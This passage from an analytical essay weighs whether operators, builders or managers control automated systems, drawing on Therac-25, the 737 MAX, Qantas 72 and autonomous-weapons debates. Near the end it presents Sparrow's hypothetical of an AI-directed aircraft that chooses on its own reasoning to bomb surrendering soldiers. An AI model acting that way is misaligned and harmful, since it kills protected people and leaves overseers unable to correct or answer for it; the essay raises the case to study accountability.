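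The autopilot disconnected soon after the first spikes, and the captain took manual control amid a stream of warnings, many of them false. About two minutes later the nose dropped sharply. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft took about two seconds to respond. It had lost 650 feet by the time he levelled it. Less than three minutes later, it pitched down again, less severely. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 people seriously. The crew did not know what was wrong or whether it would happen a third time. They diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed safely about 50 minutes after the first dive.

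The landing supports the view that operators hold control. The designers had not foreseen the failure and had left no procedure for it. The pilots had to decide which warnings to believe, where to go, and how to fly an aircraft they no longer trusted, and nobody on the ground could have done this for them.

The dives are evidence against this view. During the first, which caused most of the injuries, the captain was alert, had his hand on the sidestick, and made the right correction immediately. He had full authority over the flight, but the software kept his command from taking effect for about two seconds. By the second dive, he knew that the aircraft might pitch down and still could not prevent it. The crew had a great deal of control over how the flight ended but almost none over the dives.

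### A right to intervene and the ability to do so

The main objection to this view is that operators may have the right to intervene without being able to. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Defense News reported. She cited Ukraine, where AI has shortened some decisions from hours to minutes, and questioned whether one person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and act before it did harm. In many cases, she said, the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine.

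Amoroso and Tamburrini accept much of this. They expect supervision at level 4 to become perfunctory as offensive weapons get faster, and they warn that people trust a machine too readily when their only role is to veto its decisions. How often this happens needs to be tested in experiments on operators. The concession is still a large one, because a veto is the only power many operators have.

Defenders of the view reply that organisations can fix this with better training, better interfaces and more time. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require weapons to show operators what the machine has detected and why it proposes a target, and armies to teach personnel how each weapon is likely to fail. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, also asked Congress for specialised training. But he pointed out that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can produce very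 different results, and that the reasons for a recommendation can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. These problems make it harder to build an interface that accurately explains the machine's choice.

Time is the hardest of the three to provide. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule would slow most attacks to a pace that people can follow, which they consider an advantage because it lowers the risk of machines escalating a conflict by accident. Armies that expect a faster enemy will see the slower pace as a disadvantage. According to the NDTV report, the speed of future warfare is a reason in the new American doctrine why the armed forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems.

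What happened after flight 72 suggests that the reply can work where there is enough time. Airbus gave A330 crews a procedure for switching off a unit that failed in this way. When the same type of unit failed on another Qantas A330 on 27 December 2008, the crew followed the procedure and returned to Perth without a dive. The aircraft might not have dived even without the procedure, since the Australian investigators knew of only one such dive in more than 28 million flight hours. But its pilots did know which switches to press, unlike the crew of flight 72.

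They knew because the manufacturer had studied the first failure and written instructions. The other remedies also depend on people who are not operators. Builders design the interface, and the EU AI Act requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Managers decide how much training an operator gets and how many systems one person has to watch.

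## The view that builders hold control

An operator can respond only to what a system displays, in the time it allows, and with the actions it accepts. Builders decide all of this, so on this view they settle most outcomes before anyone starts using the system. On Qantas flight 72, for example, the software delayed the captain's correction. A builder's decision also has a wider effect than an operator's, because it applies to every copy of the system rather than to one flight or one patient. Trabucco counts developers as one of three groups that share control, but supporters of the builder view think developers hold most of it.

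Hardly anyone denies that builders limit what operators can do. Showing that they also control the result is harder, because they may limit operators without knowing what will happen.

### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how designers can weaken operators without meaning to. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer does the normal work and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers of such systems often think of the operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

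One of these tasks is to take over in an emergency. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but this skill fades without practice. Someone who has only watched the controls for months may overcorrect, make the process swing back and forth, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people acquire it properly only by running the plant. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on workers who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack this experience.

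The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. People who controlled a plant manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over has no time for this. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than they do for ordinary work.

The other task, watching the automatic system, is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A company also installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this task impossible, because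 the operator cannot follow the decisions in real time and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. If a process can fail within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

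Builders and managers have to provide all of these remedies, which supports the view that builders hold control. But Bainbridge argued that the more advanced a system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Her argument shows that builders largely determine how well an operator can intervene, but this does not mean they determine the outcome. She also knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

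### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the overdose or its complications. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

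The machine could treat a patient with an electron beam, or turn the electrons into X-rays to reach deeper tissue. The X-ray mode needed an electron current about 100 times stronger, because a metal filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it would hit the patient in concentrated form.

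An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that blocked the beam if the equipment was not set up safely. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had developed the software over several years, partly from code for older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors but put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

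When the machine detected a fault, the screen often showed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not explain the numbers. Most faults were harmless, and a therapist at one clinic reported that one kind occurred about 40 times on some days. If the machine classed a fault as minor, the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times in a row. One operator testified that her instructors had told her of so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

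On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator setting up a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to confirm the other settings. The screen showed that the machine was ready. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and a reading that the patient had received far too little radiation, and she pressed "P" to proceed with the treatment.

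The operator was outside the shielded room and could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The builder had no part in either problem. The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back and was getting up from the table when the second beam hit him, and he died five months later.

The cause was timing. After an operator entered a prescription, the software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it checked for corrections only during the first part of that period. If the operator made a correction later in the eight seconds, the screen showed it and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. Fast typists were therefore more likely to trigger the fault. The dose sensors could not measure such an intense beam accurately and gave a low reading,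 so the operator had a reason, from what the screen showed, to repeat the dose.

A normal single dose was about 200 rads (the rad was the unit of absorbed radiation then in use). The table gives later estimates of the doses the patients received, along with AECL's responses.

| Accident | Estimated dose in rads | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000 | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was not possible |
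| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Suspected a faulty switch, could not reproduce the failure, and claimed that its modifications made the machine at least 100,000 times safer |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but probably lower than in 1987 | Wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the injury |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
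| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Reproduced the fault after the hospital's physicist explained how |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Found a different software fault |

The best evidence for builder control in this case comes from the Therac-20, which had the same software error. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it. He found that their unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the error. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam from coming on, so no patient was hurt. Similar edits by operators were deadly on the Therac-25, from which AECL had removed these circuits.

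AECL did not understand its own machine, however. After the second accident at Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the fault depended on how fast she edited. An AECL engineer who tried to reproduce it failed until Hager told him to type faster. AECL's choices had largely determined what would happen to the patients, but the company lacked the information it needed for meaningful control. Its ignorance is a poor excuse, because it could have investigated sooner.

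Users and regulators also had to push AECL to repair the machine. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check on the turntable's position in September 1985, and the Canadian regulator asked for one that November. AECL agreed to add it only in 1987, after the sixth accident.

### Why people overlook the builders

When an automated system fails, people usually look first at the pilot or the person at the console, even if the builders strongly influenced what it did. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019), argues that such an operator can become a *moral crumple zone*, someone who takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator absorbs blame in a similar way, and that this protects the technology's reputation.

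One of her cases is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. Elish accepts that the crew should have been able to recover, but she describes how the design misled them. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. When the angle of the wings became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

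Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots encourage people to blame the pilot. The American standard counts an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, but doesn't test whether a surprised pilot can manage the handover. If the handover fails, the autopilot has still met the standard, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

People may also hold a driver responsible even when they know it is unreasonable to do so. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, who studies human-robot interaction at the university, described simulation studies of automated driving in which participants did this.

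Elish gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. Inquiries had already found fault with the manufacturer before the overdoses became widely known, and the *New York Times* attributed them in a headline to a "computer mistake". Her account therefore explains why people often overlook builders, but does not prove that builders are in control. She thinks control is spread among designers, managers, regulators and operators.

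### Certifying weapons before use

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, would replace meaningful human control over weapons with *certification*, which means proof before use that a weapon meets a set standard. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay for the magazine Technology and Society, she calls such control an illusory concept because of the weaknesses of operators. An autonomous weapon would have to perform better than people do in similar circumstances.

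She gives two examples of human control failing. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American satellite-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers missed the error. In such missions the pilot mainly carries the weapon to the point of release, long after other people have chosen and approved the target.

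The other example is from April 1994, when American F-15 pilots were enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. They mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone. A second controller on the same aircraft was in contact with the F-15s but did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

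Cummings concludes that the important decisions come before the attack, and she divides target identification into two layers. In the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions for attacking it. In the design layer, engineers have to show that the weapon can find that target and respond to changing conditions better than a person could. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings.

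Her examples are better evidence against operator control than for builder control. The F-15 pilots made a terrible mistake, but they could have held their fire. In Belgrade, the bomb apparently went where its users sent it, so a better design would not have saved the embassy. Commanders also control the strategic layer. Builders control only the design layer, although in an autonomous weapon that layer includes recognising the target.

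Cummings also wants to end the indemnity that spares American manufacturers of military weapons from paying for battlefield accidents. She would make both the industry and the armed forces prove that a weapon is safe. Liability would give manufacturers a reason to test more carefully, but the Therac-25 case suggests that its effect may be limited. When the patient in Georgia sued AECL in November 1985, the company did not investigate her injury. Leveson and Turner add that fear of liability makes companies less willing to reveal their engineering mistakes.

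### The limits of testing

Cummings admits the main difficulty with certification. In 2019 she wrote that engineers could not predict when an image-recognition program would misidentify an object, such as a school bus lying on its side, and did not know how to test for such errors. The problem is most serious in unforeseen conditions, which are common in war. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2019, but engineers cannot use a better average score to predict which unfamiliar scene will cause the next mistake.

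A good record is not enough to show that a machine is safe. The centre in Tyler treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first accident. Suppose each patient faced the same independent risk *p* of a serious overdose. The chance that 500 patients in a row would escape harm is (1 − *p*)^500, which is still 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 in 170. To rule out a risk of one in a million with the same confidence, the centre would have had to treat about three million patients without an accident. Even that record would be a reliable guide only if future patients and operators resembled the earlier ones.

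A defender of certification can reply that if nobody can test a system adequately, nobody should deploy it. Cummings herself argues in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) that generative AI should not control any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations, or false outputs. Bainbridge similarly advises against building a process that can fail too fast and too badly. This reply is a good answer to the charge that certification would approve unsafe weapons, but it weakens the claim that builders hold control, because builders do not fully control a system whose behavior they cannot predict. A customer or commander also often decides whether to deploy the system, and managers can overrule engineers who object.

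Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, observes that nearly all standards for safety-critical software check whether a program meets its requirements, but argues that in almost all accidents involving software, the requirements themselves were wrong. She adds that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting, as the error shared by the Therac-20 and the Therac-25 showed. A certificate for the program alone would therefore prove little. The American approval process had a similar weakness in the 1980s. The FDA required AECL only to show that the Therac-25 was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, although the company had moved much of the responsibility for safety into software.

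Leveson also gives an example of certification that seems to work. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, set up after the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963, accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing, which excludes estimated probabilities of future failure. Before the programme, the navy lost a submarine about every three years. In the 54 years before Leveson wrote, it lost none that were in the programme. Other improvements may explain part of this record. Inspectors can also examine a weld or a valve far more directly than they can examine how a trained AI system will respond to a new situation.

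Researchers are still assembling methods for testing AI. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites work on fuzz testing, which feeds a program unusual inputs to see what breaks it, and on measuring how much of a system the tests have exercised. It also cites the periodic safety reviews of nuclear power plants. Similar reviews of AI would make certification recurring, which suits software that changes after release. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), calls for strict testing instead of outright bans, though it considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons. Regulators would also have to agree on which weapons the rules cover. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), there is still no universally accepted standard for deciding whether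 a weapon is fully autonomous.

Builders can also restrict a system's use through the way they supply it. OpenAI's national security chief said the company's defence deal provides its models only through the cloud, so nobody can integrate them directly into weapons or sensors, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI. A model in the cloud could still help people choose targets, so the restriction covers only some military uses. CIGI also reports growing momentum for start-ups that want to put AI directly into weapons. A builder's refusal has little effect if the customer can buy a similar system from someone else.

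## The view that managers and commanders hold control

Managers set the limits within which builders and operators work. They choose the builders' budget and deadline, and they decide which rules operators must follow and how much training they get. They also decide whether to use the system at all. On this view, that decision matters most, because a badly designed system harms nobody until someone puts it into use.

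### Who decides on an air strike

*Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes a routine bombing mission. Its author, Merel Ekelhof, spoke with more than 50 practitioners to study military targeting. In the 2018 post, an F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, and a recommendation of which weapons to use. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already vetted and approved the target.

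The pilot loads the coordinates and flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. A computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot probably never sees the target, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse whether the attack is lawful. Other people have made most of the important decisions before take-off, as they had in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

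In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Ekelhof argues that debates about meaningful human control concentrate too much on the operator and the moment of firing, and leave out the people who set objectives, approve targets and estimate civilian harm. She wants any analysis of human control to start from how armed forces actually choose and attack targets. Roorda applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015). He argues that a state could lawfully use them in many situations if it followed steps like NATO's and people still decided when and how to use each weapon.

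The F-16 example is good evidence that the pilot has little control over the choice of target, but it doesn't show that the commander has full control. Ekelhof herself calls the control "distributed". The commander relies on analysts to say what the compound is, and the people who approve a target may not yet know which weapon will hit it. The pilot's role can also be quite different when a target appears unexpectedly during a flight.

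### Command responsibility

The law of war treats commanders as controlling an operation even though they do not control every shot. Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent, report or punish them. It applies at every level of command, including the civilian leadership.

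A US Army lawyer, Matthew Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, uses this doctrine to define meaningful human control. He argues that it should mean the control that a commander needs in order to command responsibly. Designers would have to build an autonomous weapon so that commanders can do three things:

- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least the time and the area in which it operates;
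- investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

Miller imagines a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. Enemy tanks use the main roads, which run through towns. The commander could confine the weapon to stretches of road far from any town, use it when there is little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks. Closer to a town, she might have to add no-fire areas or have a person supervise the weapon. If the enemy might jam the radio link to that person, she would also need to program the weapon in advance to either carry on or stop when it loses contact.

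This commander has a good deal of control without touching the weapon. But all her choices depend on its error rate, which she knows only from other people's tests. If the weapon makes more mistakes on her roads than it made in testing, her precautions may be too weak, and she cannot know this beforehand.

*Meaningful Human Command* proposes a way to give commanders more of this knowledge. They would approve a weapon's future actions in an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before signing, commanders would work with the system in exercises and simulations, which engineers would slow down for very fast weapons and speed up for very slow ones. This would give commanders time to think, which they lack during an attack. It is still an open question whether autonomous systems behave predictably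 enough for such a directive to be reliable.

Critics see a loophole in Miller's approach, because a commander who takes every reasonable precaution is not liable if the weapon still does something that nobody could have foreseen. Miller accepts this, but he thinks it can happen only once, because the commander must then investigate and can no longer call the problem unforeseeable. His answer is good for a fault that repeats, such as an error in a bomb's guidance system, but weaker for an image-recognition program, which may make a different mistake in each unfamiliar scene. Miller partly concedes this, writing that if investigators cannot work out why an AI system acted as it did, commanders will probably have to restrict its use severely or give it up.

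### Leveson's control loop

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, the engineer who helped reconstruct the Therac-25 accidents, treats an organisation and its regulators as a hierarchy, which she calls a *safety control structure*. Lawmakers set limits for a regulator, the regulator sets limits for a company, and the company's managers set limits for its engineers and operators. Each level gives commands to the level below and depends on it for feedback. An accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended, if the commands and feedback fail to keep the system within safe limits.

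A single loop between a manager and a team of engineers might run like this:

1. The manager gives the engineers a goal and some limits, such as a delivery date and a rule that no single fault may cause a crash.
2. The engineers design the product and test it.
3. They report the results to the manager, along with any problems that customers have found.
4. The manager compares these reports with what he or she believes about the product, and changes the instructions if necessary.

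Leveson argues that to control anything, a person needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and a reasonably accurate picture of the thing being controlled. Managers usually have goals and the authority to act on them, but their feedback depends largely on what others tell them, and so does the accuracy of their picture. Her account explains how a manager can have great influence over a product and still misunderstand it. Leveson counts engineers and operators as controllers too.

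### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lets readers trace who decided what. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so it is not neutral, but they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and interviewed the leaders of the MAX programme.

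The MAX was an update of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its larger, repositioned engines made it handle less smoothly near a stall than the rules required. Boeing's engineers considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage measured too large an angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. On both flights a sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover.

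Commercial managers set the goal that influenced much of what followed. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and airlines save money if their pilots can move to a new aircraft without simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that promised at least $1 million off each MAX if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US, required such training. Southwest eventually had firm orders for 200 aircraft and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

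This objective affected decisions lower in the organisation. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computer-based airspeed indicator that pilots could compare with the ordinary one. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. The same year, a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They may not have needed an order from above, because the programme's goal already gave them a reason.

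Boeing's engineers and test pilots had a more direct part in the assumption about how fast pilots would react. The FAA presumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving without a command, and deal with it within four seconds. Boeing assumed that an unwanted MCAS activation would look the same to pilots. In a 2012 simulator test, one test pilot responded in about four seconds with a colleague's help. Another took more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked his colleagues whether they should rate the failure as catastrophic, assuming that some pilots would be too slow. Boeing kept a lower rating, which did not require a backup such as a second sensor.

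Six internal documents repeated the slow result between 2015 and 2018, but the committee's staff found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about it. The two most senior people on the programme, Teal and general manager Keith Leverkuhn, said they had not known about it either.

The test also left out much of what made the real flights difficult. A faulty sensor sets off several warnings at once, and the US National Transportation Safety Board, which the committee quotes, found that Boeing had never evaluated how these combined warnings would affect pilots. The safety board examined both crashes and an earlier Lion Air flight with the same problem, and on all three flights the pilots reacted differently from what Boeing had assumed. The regulator shares responsibility for the assumption, since an international review panel found no studies to support the FAA's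 guidance on reaction times.

Engineers also had a chance to end MCAS's reliance on one sensor. Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. An earlier version of MCAS, on a US Air Force tanker, used at least two and could move the stabiliser only once per activation. In December 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether using one sensor made MCAS vulnerable if that sensor failed. The following March, Teal and Leverkuhn approved a redesign that let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. After a test flight in June, the same engineer raised concerns about repeated activations. When someone asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. The engineers and test pilots who met to discuss these concerns saw no need for a redesign to deal with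 a faulty sensor.

Both Boeing and the FAA were involved in the decision to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after the redesign was approved, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove the references to MCAS. He wrote that it operated only far outside normal flying conditions. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee's staff could not establish whether Forkner did. Leverkuhn said he had not known about the request, and Teal could not recall whether he had. Boeing denies hiding MCAS and says it told regulators and customers about the system many times. It had described an early version to Southwest in 2014, for example, but that information did not reach the airline's pilots.

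The pilots still had some power to intervene. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS activated wrongly on the same aircraft. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it when MCAS activated more than 20 times on their flight.

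Managers therefore had great influence over the MAX, but much less control over MCAS than their titles suggest. When Teal approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted too slowly. He said he had relied on the engineers' advice, and no engineers reported directly to him. In terms of Leveson's loop, the engineers received the goal of avoiding simulator training, but the managers never learned of the test result that should have led someone to question it.

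### Computers that NORAD did not want

Sometimes even the commander who uses a system has little say in choosing it. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, ran an underground centre in Colorado that warned of missile attacks. In 1970 the US Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided that NORAD would use the standard computers of a worldwide military network. NORAD protested that these would not meet its needs.

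An audit for Congress by the General Accounting Office (GAO), *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), largely vindicated NORAD. The computers had so little capacity that NORAD had to put off 49 requirements for missile warning and use less accurate methods to track most of the more than 4,000 objects in orbit. It also spent nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of its software resources, on making the standard software respond in real time. The commander could not control the contractors properly either. He asked three times, without success, for the programme's managers to move from Massachusetts to Colorado.

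The GAO had recommended exempting NORAD from the standard computers, but the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979. Two months later, on 9 November, someone accidentally fed test data into the live computers, which reported a mass attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how the report woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was about to ring President Carter when he learned it was false. Two more false alarms followed on 3 and 6 June 1980. NORAD regularly tested its lines by sending out warning messages with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. A faulty chip, which according to the GAO cost 46 cents, replaced the zeros with other numbers.

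The GAO attributed these alarms to errors in procedure and to software that did too little checking of outgoing messages, not to the computers that NORAD had not wanted. The National Security Archive calls the computer system "overworked", so its lack of capacity may have contributed in 1979, but the audit does not establish this. The audit is strong evidence that people above NORAD restricted what the command could do, but much weaker evidence that they caused the false alarms.

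NORAD's remedies also illustrate managers' power. NORAD set up a separate test centre for $16 million so that nobody would have to test software on the live system. It changed the test messages and gave its command post a display of the warnings that the computers were sending to other posts. These changes required money and new procedures, which managers could provide once they knew about the problem, without replacing the computers.

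### Where engineers place responsibility

Some engineers share the view that other people make the important decisions. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Under responsible AI guidelines, engineers are supposed to consider how their systems might cause harm, but many of those interviewed did not think they had the power, skill or duty to do so. They typically built one component from other people's components and passed it on, so they tended to see the ethical questions as a job for someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

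The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its 27 interviews cannot show how common the attitude was or prove that managers have control. An engineer who works on one component may have good reason to feel powerless, but also has an interest in believing that somebody else is responsible. The engineers often had suppliers or customers in mind rather than their own managers.

The FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check designs on its behalf. Boeing surveyed these representatives in 2016, while the MAX was going through certification. According to the House committee, 39 per cent of those who replied had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Such pressure could help explain why engineers' doubts were not passed on further. But at least four representatives knew about the slow simulator test, and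 the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, although they could have done so without going through their managers.

### Authority without knowledge

The main objection to this view is that managers often do not know enough to use their authority, as the 737 MAX illustrates. Someone who can order a second sensor but does not know that the system relies on only one has only formal control over that choice.

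Defenders can reply that managers also have the power to find out what they don't know. Miller points out that commanders must seek information that is reasonably available, and may not trust assurances they should have known were unreliable. Teal could have asked how many sensors MCAS used, and a correct answer would have taken a few seconds. By this standard, his ignorance was partly a failure to use the control he had.

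The reply has limits, because managers depend on experts for answers as well as warnings. If Teal had asked in June 2016 what would happen when a sensor failed, the engineers might have given him the same wrong answer they gave one another. Managers can guard against this by paying for independent tests and protecting people who bring bad news, but they have to do so before they know which question matters.

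Managers need far less technical knowledge to stop using a system than to correct it, but they may be unwilling to accept the cost of stopping. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the MAX, told the general manager of the 737 programme that the military would halt production over safety problems like those he was seeing. Production continued after the general manager replied, by Pierson's account, that the military is not a profit-making organisation.

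After the Lion Air crash, regulators could likewise have grounded the MAX without knowing how to rewrite MCAS. Grounding it would have prevented the second crash, in Ethiopia. The FAA let it keep flying until 13 March 2019, three days after that crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had grounded it.

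## The view that control is shared, or held by nobody

In the 737 MAX case, engineers, managers, regulators and pilots each had some power to prevent a crash, but none had all of it. Supporters of this view think that is normal. The pessimists among them think control is often so scattered, or so much of it handed over to a machine, that nobody has enough to be fairly held responsible. The optimists think shared control can be real control if organisations arrange it properly.

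### Many hands and missing hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson called the scattering of control "the problem of many hands", according to NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game*. When harm results from a group's decisions, or from circumstances that build up over time, a search for one culprit can hide the real causes and produce a scapegoat. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, restate the four barriers to accountability that she described:

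- *Many hands.* So many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible for it.
- *Bugs.* Developers shrug off responsibility by suggesting that software errors are unavoidable.
- *The computer as scapegoat.* People blame the machine as if it were a moral agent.
- *Ownership without liability.* Companies own software without having to answer for the harm it does.

The fluorouracil death in Canada is a case of many hands, but investigators could still work out what each person had done and could have done differently. A *responsibility gap* is worse because nobody has enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible, however good the records are. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn create such gaps. People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias thinks neither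 can be responsible for a learning machine's behaviour if neither can predict it, even in principle. He argues that society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, a paper whose title Article 36 later reused, turned this idea into a case against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. There is no targeting error. The AI has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial instead. His argument has five steps:

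1. *Someone must be answerable.* An army fights justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. To kill people without anyone accepting responsibility is to treat them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why.
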